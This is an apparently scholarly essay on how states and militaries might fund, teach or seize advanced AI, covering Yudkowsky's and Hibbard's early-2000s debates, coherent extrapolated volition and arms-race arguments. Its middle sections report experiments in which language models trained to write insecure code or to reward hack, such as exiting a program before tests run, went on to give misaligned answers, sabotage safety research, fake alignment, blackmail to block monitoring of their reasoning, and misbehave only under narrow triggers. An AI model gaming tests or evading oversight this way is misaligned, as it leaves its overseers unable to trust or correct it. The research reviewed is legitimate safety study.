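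The argument also requires the copies to share a goal, because the theorem is only about probabilities. Two copies of a chess program can agree exactly about who is winning while playing against each other. Yudkowsky's copies would both try to find out what is right, and neither would favor the people who built or used it. If they disagreed about which side to fight for, they would therefore be disagreeing about facts or about morality, which both would treat as a question with an answer. If each copy's final goal were instead the victory of its own country, they could agree about everything and still fight each other.

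An army that understood this would have two obvious ways to keep its copy fighting. The first would be to stop the copies from communicating, or to make each distrust the other's messages because an enemy could have forged them. This might not be enough, because a copy could take the mere fact that its twin was fighting for the other side as evidence that its own instructions were incomplete, though it could also conclude that someone had lied to its twin. The second would be to replace the shared goal with loyalty, which would solve the military problem but make the AI a tool again.

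### What a military grant asks for

Yudkowsky wondered whether a DARPA grant would ordinarily specify a soldier of conscience. If someone familiar with the military told him it would not, he would take that as a strong reason not to develop a seed AI with money intended for a weapons system.

Rapid Knowledge Formation, a DARPA project that Reed managed for a while, gives a small indication of what DARPA asked for at the time. The project produced KRAKEN, a system for entering knowledge into a computer, and Cycorp's report covers KRAKEN's performance in three annual evaluations. Such evaluations are a sensible way to monitor a tool whose purpose everyone has agreed in advance, and Cyc did not yet have goals of its own that could lead it to object to that purpose.

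Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) provide broader evidence from later years in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They studied 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023 in which the US Department of Defense invited researchers to apply for funding. They built a searchable database, grouped invitations that recurred from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages by topic. They then chose documents to read closely.

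Even calls for "basic research", which is supposed to have no particular application, pointed towards military uses. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship offered funding for ambitious "blue sky" work but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggested it might help aim artillery. In calls that were not limited to basic research, the Air Force wanted ways to train target-recognition software on synthetic data and to pass information about targets automatically from sensors to weapons.

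In these examples the sponsor specifies what a system should do for the armed forces, as a buyer of tools would. This makes "no" the likelier answer to Yudkowsky's question about grants but doesn't settle it. Widder and colleagues regard their reading as indicative, and they were studying how funding recruits researchers, not whether an AI may refuse orders. A call for proposals also describes what an agency hopes to fund, which may differ from what the contract eventually requires. Widder and colleagues also found that the department adapts its calls to what researchers are interested in and promise to deliver, so researchers who wanted a sponsor to protect an AI's refusals would have some chance of getting the idea into a call.

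The study is more directly relevant to Yudkowsky's honesty condition. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because it lets them see their work as unconnected to its eventual use. For example, Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Department of Defense. In a debate over the ethics of such funding, its computer science school counted an autonomous tactical vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it. A researcher who accepted this reasoning could honestly tell a young AI that its work had nothing to do with killing, but would still be giving it a rationalisation.

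### Insecure code

Nobody has built the kind of AI that Yudkowsky was writing about. Today's neural networks do not keep their values in a separate place where training on a task cannot reach them. When developers train a network to do one thing, they adjust the same numbers that produce the rest of its behaviour. (A network that an army uses without further training does not change, so for these systems the question is about training for combat more than about combat itself.)

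Two experiments from 2025 tested how far the effects of training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can spread. The researchers did not study combat or set out to test Yudkowsky's claim, so applying their results to it takes some inference. They also did not train any model to abandon a justified refusal, so the results do not address his main worry.

Betley and colleagues (2025) carried out the first experiment, on what they named emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe and partly repeat it in *Conditional misalignment*. The original team trained language models on examples in which a user asks for help with programming and the assistant supplies code with security holes, unasked and without warning. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. After this training,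 OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the questions were formatted like a coding task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper that builds on the experiment, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available programming model.

The experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code as before, but the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as showing students what to avoid. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that, in the teaching version, the assistant's behaviour makes sense without assuming that it means harm.

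This counts against the claim that a task cannot damage an AI's values, at least when the AI is a neural network. Writing insecure code is a much smaller wrong than fighting in an unjust war, yet its effects spread to unrelated subjects. But the control gives some support to Yudkowsky's reasons for the claim. He thought the damage depended less on what the AI did than on what people told it about why, and the same code had very different effects depending on the reason given for it.

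The reason did not have to be true, though. The researchers invented the students and the classes, and the story still protected the model from misalignment. In a later experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code while telling it, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This also reduced misalignment on the standard questions, although it gave no justification for the code. The effect in these models seems to depend on whether the accompanying text accounts for the behaviour. Yudkowsky's condition concerned the speaker's sincerity, which a model has no obvious way to check.

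The protection is also less complete than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the teaching version and collected 100 answers to each of the eight questions from the original study. The model showed almost no misalignment. When they added text about preparing class materials to the same questions, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, including a remark that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching examples, reached only 0.3% with the classroom wording, so the weakness varies between models.

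In another experiment, they tied the bad behaviour to an even narrower setting by training GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when they changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. By analogy, an AI that had learned to do something terrible in combat might pass every test its developers gave it in an office.

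The same paper offers the closest thing to a test of "Oops". The researchers took models they had trained on insecure code and retrained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. GPT-4o's misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When it was prompted to format its answers like code, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times higher than without the prompt. The original GPT-4o's rate was zero. The misalignment that remained after retraining therefore showed up when the answers resembled the code the model had learned it from. Yudkowsky expected his AI to notice the mistake and correct itself, but here the developers had to know that a correction was needed.

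### Permission to cheat

The second experiment comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat this way on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

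When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, as Dubiński and colleagues report. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the model had already learned from human writing to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that the permission broke this association. They also tried ordinary safety training on conversations afterwards, which eliminated misalignment in conversation, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own. In this case, the later safety training worked less well than telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable.

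Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and included hints about how to cheat. One trick was to exit the program before the tests ran. They then measured misalignment in simulated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor its thinking. In another, it worked at a trading firm and could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would persuade the board to expand the model's role.

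Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, except when a line in their instructions called the cheating "aligned behavior in this case". Models given that line also learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never did.

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give the model the permission beforehand, as a belief. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model adopted the belief by every measure they used. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had received no permission. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. They suspect that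 the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break.

This result is a problem for any army that hopes to protect an AI by first teaching it a doctrine of just war. The AI might learn the doctrine, defend it when questioned and still suffer moral damage from its training. Yudkowsky expected that a sincere explanation would leave the AI able to correct itself, but if an AI's stated beliefs predict so little about how later training will affect it, its developers would struggle to tell whether the explanation had worked.

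Even permission in the instructions is not dependable. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues (2026), in another replication, found no measurable benefit from it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad behaviour could still return in response to a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction saying that this was its special role. When they later gave it the same instruction and asked the unrelated test questions, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 had written those training examples itself, which made the problem milder, and examples written by another model raised the figure to 21.6%. In a different model, including written-out reasoning in the training examples reduced the effect considerably. For a military AI, the obvious trigger would be the wartime instruction that had justified the killing, and an army would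 presumably keep using it.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that permission works less well the more strongly a model already associates a behaviour with malice. This might explain why Anthropic had more success with cheating on tests than Dubiński's team had with insecure code or with a model trained to take on Hitler's persona. It is hard to guess where killing in combat would fall, because the human writing these models learn from describes it as murder in some places and as duty in others, and a model would start combat training with both associations.

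## Who would teach and speak to the AI first: the dispute of 2003 and 2004

The people who first train, instruct and talk with an AI teach it what people want. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, a young AI had almost no other source of information about right and wrong. Bill Hibbard pointed out in 2003 that these people would probably have employers with aims of their own.

### What a programmer's word was worth

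In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gives a numerical example in which one statement from the programmers nearly settles an AI's judgment of an action. The AI initially thinks the action is 90% likely to be Friendly. It expects its programmers to approve a Friendly action 80% of the time and object to it only once in 10,000 times. It expects them to object to an unFriendly action 90% of the time and approve it 1% of the time. Otherwise, it expects them to say nothing. Approval raises the AI's estimate to 99.86%, and an objection lowers it to 0.1%.

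Silence raises the estimate slightly, to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad. But in a secret project, a researcher who lacks the clearance to see a plan cannot object to it, and an AI that did not know this would count his silence as weak approval.

Now suppose the AI has two teachers. It is allocating medicine in a war, and it plans to treat soldiers who can return to the fight before civilians with worse wounds. An officer tells it the plan is right, and a civilian researcher tells it the plan is wrong. Assume Yudkowsky's figures apply to both people and they judge independently. The odds that the plan is Friendly start at 9 to 1. The officer's approval is 80 times as likely if the plan is Friendly, which raises the odds to 720 to 1. The researcher's objection is 9,000 times as likely if the plan is unFriendly, which cuts the odds to 0.08 to 1,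 or a probability of about 7%. The AI drops the plan. It would also drop the plan if the officer objected and the researcher approved, because Yudkowsky's figures assume that people hardly ever object by mistake.

If officers had instead taught the AI first and told it that civilians object to 30% of Friendly military plans, the researcher's objection would be only three times as likely for an unFriendly plan as for a Friendly one. After hearing the same two opinions, the AI would put the odds at 240 to 1 in the plan's favour, which makes it more than 99% sure that the plan is Friendly. The 30% is invented for this example, but any first teacher can tell the AI how far to believe the people who speak to it later.

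Yudkowsky saw that this was circular, since the AI has only the programmers' word that their word is reliable. He thought this was acceptable as long as the programmers were in fact reliable. If they weren't, the AI had some protection, because untrustworthy programmers would also claim to be trustworthy, so the claim could not remove a doubt the AI had picked up elsewhere. He imagined a mature AI that reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers have badly overstated their confidence in everything. That AI would never again give any of their statements more than 99.8% confidence. But this protection depends on the AI finding a reason for doubt, and whoever controls what a young AI reads can delay that for a long time.

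His main remedy, which he later described to Leitl, was for the AI to learn why its teachers said what they said. In the medicine example, the officer may want to save as many lives as possible and believe that soldiers who recover will shorten the war. The AI can then keep the goal of saving lives while checking whether those soldiers would in fact shorten the war.

Or the officer may simply think that his own side counts for more. Yudkowsky compares this to giving half weight to the wishes of anyone whose surname starts with P. People reject that because having such a name is no reason to be treated differently. The officer could offer a better reason, for example that the soldiers risked their lives for others, but the AI would have to ask whether the enemy's wounded had done the same.

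If all this works, who first spoke to the AI gradually stops mattering. Yudkowsky expected two AIs with different teachers to end up more alike than their teachers, because people who are repeatedly asked "why?" eventually give reasons that others share. If both teachers also sincerely wanted the result not to depend on them, he thought the AIs would quite probably be identical.

He admitted that the AI needed some correct content from the start, including the belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad. An officer could supply this as well as a civilian. But if the officer taught the AI that "good" means whatever headquarters orders, the AI might use its skill at finding causes to work out what headquarters really wanted.

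### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard posted his critique to SL4 and another AI mailing list in May 2003. He expected the breakthrough ideas to come from individual researchers, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone. But he doubted their wishes would matter much, because they would publish their work, do it for hire or sell it, or a government would seize it. He also expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers, not the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The owners of the $5 billion computers would choose what the AIs were rewarded for. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

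He also explained how they could do this while appearing to follow SIAI's advice. The guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them strictly. The full definition of Friendliness required an AI that already understood most of humanity. Something else had to guide the AI's learning before it reached that point, and SIAI left that to the programmers. A ministry with its own programmers could therefore guide the learning however it liked.

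Hibbard proposed a public movement strong enough to make elected governments regulate AI through an agency that would monitor development and enforce the rules. He compared this with the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution. He did not propose that the armed forces own the AI. He distrusted a government that built AI for its own purposes as much as a company, and wanted voters to restrain both.

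### The reply from SIAI

Yudkowsky replied within a day or so that "there is nothing to fight over". He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He agreed that his theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI, conceding much of Hibbard's second complaint, but he denied that this gap was worth fighting over.

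He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values also knows how to give it a set that fairly represents humanity. He found it hard to believe that anyone with this skill would use it for something as "small and mean" as one company's profits or one government's power. People without the skill might still build an AI by brute force, given enough computing power, but it would not have the values they thought they had given it. He described a fight over such an AI's values as a fight over "who gets to commit suicide".

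The claim about unskilled builders is about engineering, and it applies to any ministry that thinks it can simply order an AI to be loyal. Yudkowsky gives little support beyond his own disbelief for the claim about skilled builders, which concerns their character. Some of the best physicists of their generation built atomic bombs for a government, and many of them thought it was right. A skilled team might sincerely believe that its country's victory would be best for humanity. The team also might not get to choose the AI's goal, since its employer could wait for the team to solve the technical problem and then supply a different goal.

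In 2003 Yudkowsky also wrote that a young Friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all". If it had to act, it should do what its programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own, because the programmer would still understand the world better. This advice is hard to reconcile with his willingness in June 2002 to consider an infant AI that fought in a war, since fighting would require it to act in the real world.

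On regulation, he listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all. Among them were the assumptions that AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term aims, that everyone's AI improves at about the same rate with no "first" one, that anyone can reliably give an AI any morality, and that officials can tell whether a design is safe by inspecting it. He saw no hope of forcing opponents of Friendly AI to build one. He wrote that he would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even with their wholehearted cooperation.

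### Screening the teachers

Hibbard answered the next day that he had never said safe AI would be easy, or that AIs would only serve short-term aims. He repeated that there was plenty to fight over, since AIs built to maximise profit might empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs "with values for military victory may end up killing lots of people". He also pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear reactors, which are not simple either, and that Americans had decided through their political process to stop building new ones.

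In the same message, he proposed that the teachers of young AIs be well-adjusted people, monitored by the public and screened like people who control major weapons. He wanted the military's screening without its secrecy. The two are hard to separate, because a classified project can vet its staff thoroughly but cannot let the public watch them. Weapons screening also looks for stable people who will follow procedure. It would identify a teacher likely to sabotage the AI, but it would not show whether a teacher could explain right and wrong to it, or would object if superiors told them to teach it something false.

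Hibbard, though, thought the teachers mattered less than the AI's initial values, meaning whatever its learning rewarded from the start. He wanted these to be simple measures of human happiness. A baby loves its mother at first for touch, warmth and milk, and its attachment grows much richer as it learns. He expected something similar in any truly intelligent AI.

Durant Schoon, who defended SIAI's approach, asked why this growth would happen in an AI, and why it would go the right way. An AI that followed the letter of its values without understanding them might fill everyone with tiny machines that kept them blissful. He wanted the AI to know why its values were good, so that it could rebuild them if someone corrupted them. This would help if an army seized a finished AI and edited its values, because the AI might restore them, but it would help less if the army had been there from the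 beginning and had taught the AI the reasons as well.

### Time to react

In remarks that Hibbard quotes, Ben Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was mainly about how quickly AI would advance. He said some people thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, while others expected a gradual approach, in which regulation and careful peer review might help. He thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards for the gradual case, and that much of what SIAI said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

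Hibbard largely accepted this. He thought real machine intelligence was decades away, because no research at the time was making progress on connecting words and reasoning to sensory experience. He expected more years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, since a machine, like a human, would need a lot of experience to develop good judgement. In that time, he thought, the public would become frightened and politicians would act. He did not want regulation yet, and thought it would be counterproductive while nobody was close to real intelligence. He agreed that regulation would come too late to matter if the takeoff was too fast for anyone to react. Schoon had already said that in a rapid ascent "no regulatory guidelines will be able to help us".

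So the two sides agreed on what regulation could do at each speed but disagreed about which speed to plan for. A slow takeoff does not clearly favour Hibbard's hopes over his fears, because the years in which voters could organise a movement would also give a defence ministry time to notice the technology and start its own programme. The first people to talk to the AI would have less influence in a slow takeoff if the AI's owner let others use the extra time to find and correct what they had taught it.

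Hibbard also addressed an objection that Yudkowsky had raised against restraint in 2002, that rules slow down careful developers and let others take the lead. He answered that outlaw projects would be slowed too, because they would have to hide their computers and expert staff, and that firms and agencies that cooperated could bring far greater resources to the work. He put the US defence budget at $0.4 trillion and the whole federal budget at about $2.3 trillion, and found it easy to imagine a federal project for safe AI on that sort of scale. He called countries that refused to regulate "a disturbing problem" and hoped that the democracies' greater wealth would let them develop superintelligent AI first.

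### The draft regulation

Yudkowsky challenged anyone who favoured regulating AI to name one rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said nobody had ever managed it. On 29 May, Hibbard tried, while admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

His rule covered any machine that learned, meaning that its responses changed over time, and that could perform more than a set number of operations per second. He guessed that the limit should be about 10<sup>15</sup>. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train another program to measure happiness from faces, voices and body language. Large but harmless learning programs could get exemptions after inspection.

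Hibbard described a strict and a milder way to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. It would resemble the Manhattan Project, with contractors and competing designs, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee reviews of every design. Powerful chips would go only to inspected computing centres, or would stop working in large clusters that lacked a certificate. The police would recruit informers to find illegal projects. In the milder version, outside projects could also get licences, but they would have to accept inspectors in their teams and prove that their designs complied. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and an international body like the one for nuclear energy would coordinate inspections.

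The strict version goes beyond regulation, because the state would own the only legal project. It would not be military control, since the treaties rule out military use and civilian scientists oversee the reviews. But Hibbard did not say which department would run the project, so the military could run it, as the US Army ran the Manhattan Project. He relied on "an aggressive public movement" to keep the government honest. He also held that a government that builds AI will give it the government's values, so under the strict version the AI's values would depend on that movement winning and then staying in control.

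The numerical limit is outdated because it would now cover individual chips. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations per second. Hibbard had foreseen the opposite problem, that someone might reach human-level intelligence with far less computing power than he assumed, and wrote that any strategy would have to adapt.

Yudkowsky attacked the content of the rule in objections that Hibbard quotes and answers. He wrote that the AI could satisfy the rule by giving people a euphoric drug or by making vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces, and that it would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace the humans. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind looks further ahead. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value for him, but he had never thought of giving her drugs or replacing her with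 a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument. Hibbard already loved his wife, and the sound mattered to him because of her. An AI rewarded for the sound alone would have no such reason to prefer the original, however well it understood the difference. In later experiments, language models learned to pass tests without solving the problem, which is a modest version of the same failure. The flaw would be worse if it were written into law, because every licensed project would have to build it in.

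This objection does not defeat regulation itself, because Hibbard could have replaced the happiness rule and kept the inspectors. Yudkowsky complained more broadly that Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and wrote that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or SIAI.

### Asking what humanity would want

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want on reflection and act on that, regardless of who had built it. One of his stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions.

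Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred said but not given him what he wanted. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The AI would model every living person in as much detail as it needed, and would estimate what each would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would also estimate how they would influence one another as they matured together.

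In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but he really just hates Steve, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. The AI would predict that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea, so it would not count the killing as part of his volition. Many people's support for a war might not count either, though some of it might if the war really was just.

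The AI would then look for places where these individual volitions agree. Yudkowsky measures the obstacles in three ways. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If the result was too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. (He revised the essay as he wrote it, and came to think that the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the first version of the AI.)

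The procedure was meant as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace with a different AI, a constitution or nothing. The programmers therefore did not have to write down the right moral principles. Developers who write constitutions for current models are partly trying to do that.

Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. They cannot tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. The best they can do is tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They should then take this advice themselves. If two rival defence ministries went through the same exercise, neither would advise its rival to build an AI that obeyed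 the rival's general staff.

The exercise persuades only people willing to follow the advice they would give an opponent. Yudkowsky set aside builders who just wanted to take over the world and those too incautious to fear their own mistakes. He said he did not know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. A ministry that expects to build the AI first has no need to bargain with its rival, and it may see a plan that gives the enemy's citizens an equal say as a way to lose the war.

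### The power that remains

The builders would still have a good deal of power under this plan. They would choose how to define a volition and when to start, and Yudkowsky accepted that these choices could have a huge effect on the future. He ruled out adjusting the AI once it was running, which he regarded as taking over the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. The builders could refuse to go on at any point until the final decision to set the AI irrevocably in motion. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

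Someone with an off switch can steer an AI as well as stop it, if he uses the switch often enough. Yudkowsky noticed this and suggested that the programmers should get about three attempts at a starting procedure. Choosing among three outcomes gives them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thought they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen attempts, which would give them 4 bits. An official who could reject a thousand versions would have about 10 bits, and could pick the version closest to his government's wishes without writing a goal into the AI.

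In a private project, the limit of three tries depends on the programmers' self-restraint. In a government project, the chain of command would presumably control the switch, and a minister who saw a bad outcome for his country would have strong reason to ask for another try. He could also demand changes by threatening never to start the AI. The Last Judge raises a similar problem, because whoever appoints the judge can choose one who will reject anything that weakens the state. Yudkowsky acknowledged that setting up a Last Judge safely was not trivial, and left the problem for an essay that he might not have time to write.

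### Hibbard's objection and the cryptography precedent

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, agreed the new plan was an improvement, because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good". But he thought it still ignored politics. He doubted SIAI could build true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. He also doubted that humanity's extrapolated volition would converge. If it didn't, SIAI's AI would stop without doing harm, and someone else would build a different one.

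Hibbard expected that even if SIAI came first, the US government would take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. Officials might first offer to let them cooperate if they could get security clearances. If he was right, the plan would make the builder's identity irrelevant only if the builder finished the work, because a government that took over earlier could drop the plan.

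As evidence, Hibbard cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, a takeover under threat of prison is "exactly what happened" to Davida, because his work threatened the government's ability to read foreign codes. In his 2003 critique, Hibbard had written more broadly that governments might seize AI research as they had seized cryptography research in the 1970s.

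This overstates the precedent. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on Davida's application under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made it a crime for him to disclose the invention, so the threat of prison was real. But a secrecy order forbids disclosure without giving the state control of the project, and the government withdrew this one within months, after Davida and his university protested. The order also did not stop the field's most important advances. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and the RSA cipher, which put it into practice, appeared in a journal in 1978. Hibbard himself says a flood of publications followed and the government more or less gave up trying to suppress them.

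The case supports his claim that officials will act against private research when it threatens something they value, but it is weak evidence that they would take over the research themselves. Suppression failed partly because the ideas spread among many people over several years. A hard takeoff would leave no time for that, so an order that lasted a few months could be enough. But officials would first have to find the project. They knew about Davida's device because he had applied for a patent, which a small team building a seed AI would have no reason to do.

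## Why states were expected to take over, 2009 to 2017

In 2005, Hibbard had little more than one secrecy order to support his prediction that a government would seize the first serious AI project. Over the next dozen years, the discussion moved from mailing lists into law reviews, academic books and a military journal. Most writers on the subject expected states to get involved, but they disagreed about how.

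### Public money for Friendly AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted the US government to pay for Friendly AI without owning it. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he borrowed the term from SIAI but used it in a weaker sense, to mean an AI that would not decide on its own to harm people.

McGinnis thought bans on AI research were hopeless. He argued that armed forces depend on advances in computing, so no major power would give up those advances alone. A treaty would need verification, and international institutions could not even verify a ban on nuclear weapons, which need large and conspicuous facilities, whereas AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage". Bill Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. McGinnis replied that many scientists would refuse, that many governments would not let their scientists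 keep such an oath, and that even a willing scientist could not predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky had used a similar argument against restraint in 2002. McGinnis went further and concluded that the government should support the careful developers. He admitted that officials did not know enough to write requirements for Friendly AI, or even to offer a prize, since they could not define what would win it. He proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the US agency for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. In a footnote he wrote that SIAI seemed to want the government to stay out, but he thought Friendly AI needed support to get ahead of less friendly versions.

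Peer review would remove some of the pressure that Yudkowsky feared would come with weapons funding, because a panel of scientists could approve an AI that refused orders. But the proposal would protect a project mainly while it was unimportant. If a funded project produced something close to a superintelligence, nothing in the proposal would stop the Department of Defense from taking it.

McGinnis saw little danger in this, because he trusted the United States more than its rivals. He wanted it to develop battlefield robots at the same time, and argued that an army risking only machines could use less deadly force. To the objection that military AI might conflict with Friendly AI, he answered that robotic weapons did not require human-level AI, and that if they ever did, the United States would have strong reasons to stop them turning on humanity. This answer addresses the fear that an AI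 will escape control, but not the fear that it will do exactly what an American president orders.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Several supporters of the Singularity had argued that regulation of AI would fail, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Carl Shulman, a researcher at SIAI, examined how closely the two cases resemble each other in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009). He later returned to the subject with Stuart Armstrong.

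Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought AI would matter militarily because it would speed up research. A state could launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years, and use that time to develop other technologies. They did not expect robot weapons to upset the balance of power, because a country slightly behind in drones could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

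Suppose AI researchers made ten years of ordinary progress every month. A rival three months behind would face weapons thirty years ahead of its own, and the leader might be able to disarm that rival safely even if it had nuclear weapons. Leads of three months or more are not unusual. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The shortest of those gaps was three years, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have strong incentives to push AI research forward and to ensure government control of any system capable of setting off such rapid progress.

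The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. If AI only doubled the pace, a rival three months behind would be about six months behind in weapons, a gap that armies routinely tolerate.

A race would also make accidents more likely. A mistake by the first developer could kill everyone, while the winner would get most of the benefits. Running more or faster copies of an AI would speed up research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. And the state most optimistic about the risks would tend to move fastest. History offers little guidance about whether leaders would hold back. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that it was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether to build the bomb despite a serious risk of extinction.

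Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from an AI treaty than from nuclear arms control, because the nuclear powers can live with one more nuclear power but might not survive one successful AI project. They also thought such a treaty would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers in every participating country, and a state that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish. They suggested that if the first advanced AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone and slow later AI development.

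Inspection looks somewhat different now that developers train the leading models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are harder to hide than a project in a garage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) treats nuclear treaties as similar enough to offer lessons for AI. It points to a lack of political will, since most states give AI security fairly low priority and are probably less willing to accept costly inspections, though this could change if the dangers became more pressing.

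### Noticing, seizing and joining

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these questions to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought intelligence agencies were not looking hard for promising AI projects because few prestigious scientists believed superintelligence was close. He thought the agencies would probably look harder if that opinion changed. They might still miss a small team, since dangerous AI research can look like harmless research, but they could track the most talented researchers.

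Bostrom expected that a government would try to nationalise a project on its own territory if it noticed that the project was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad by espionage, theft, bribery or force, and might destroy any it could not acquire. He preferred collaboration, because rivals who shared a project would have less reason to hurry or attack each other and could pool what they knew about controlling the AI.

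A year earlier, Brian Tomasik, a writer on long-term risks, had been blunter. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he expected the US military to confiscate AI work from Google or Facebook at some point, unless the military was already secretly ahead of them. He cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the government could make breakthroughs when it tried. In a later update, he cited Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI and who thought governments would probably outspend any company once they took the subject seriously.

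Tomasik allowed for three exceptions. AI might take off before anyone realised what was coming, the developers might stay hidden long enough, or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over. Yudkowsky had planned for the last two in 1999 and 2000. Tomasik thought better surveillance would make hiding harder, and that other countries might put pressure on a safe haven as they do on countries that shelter terrorists.

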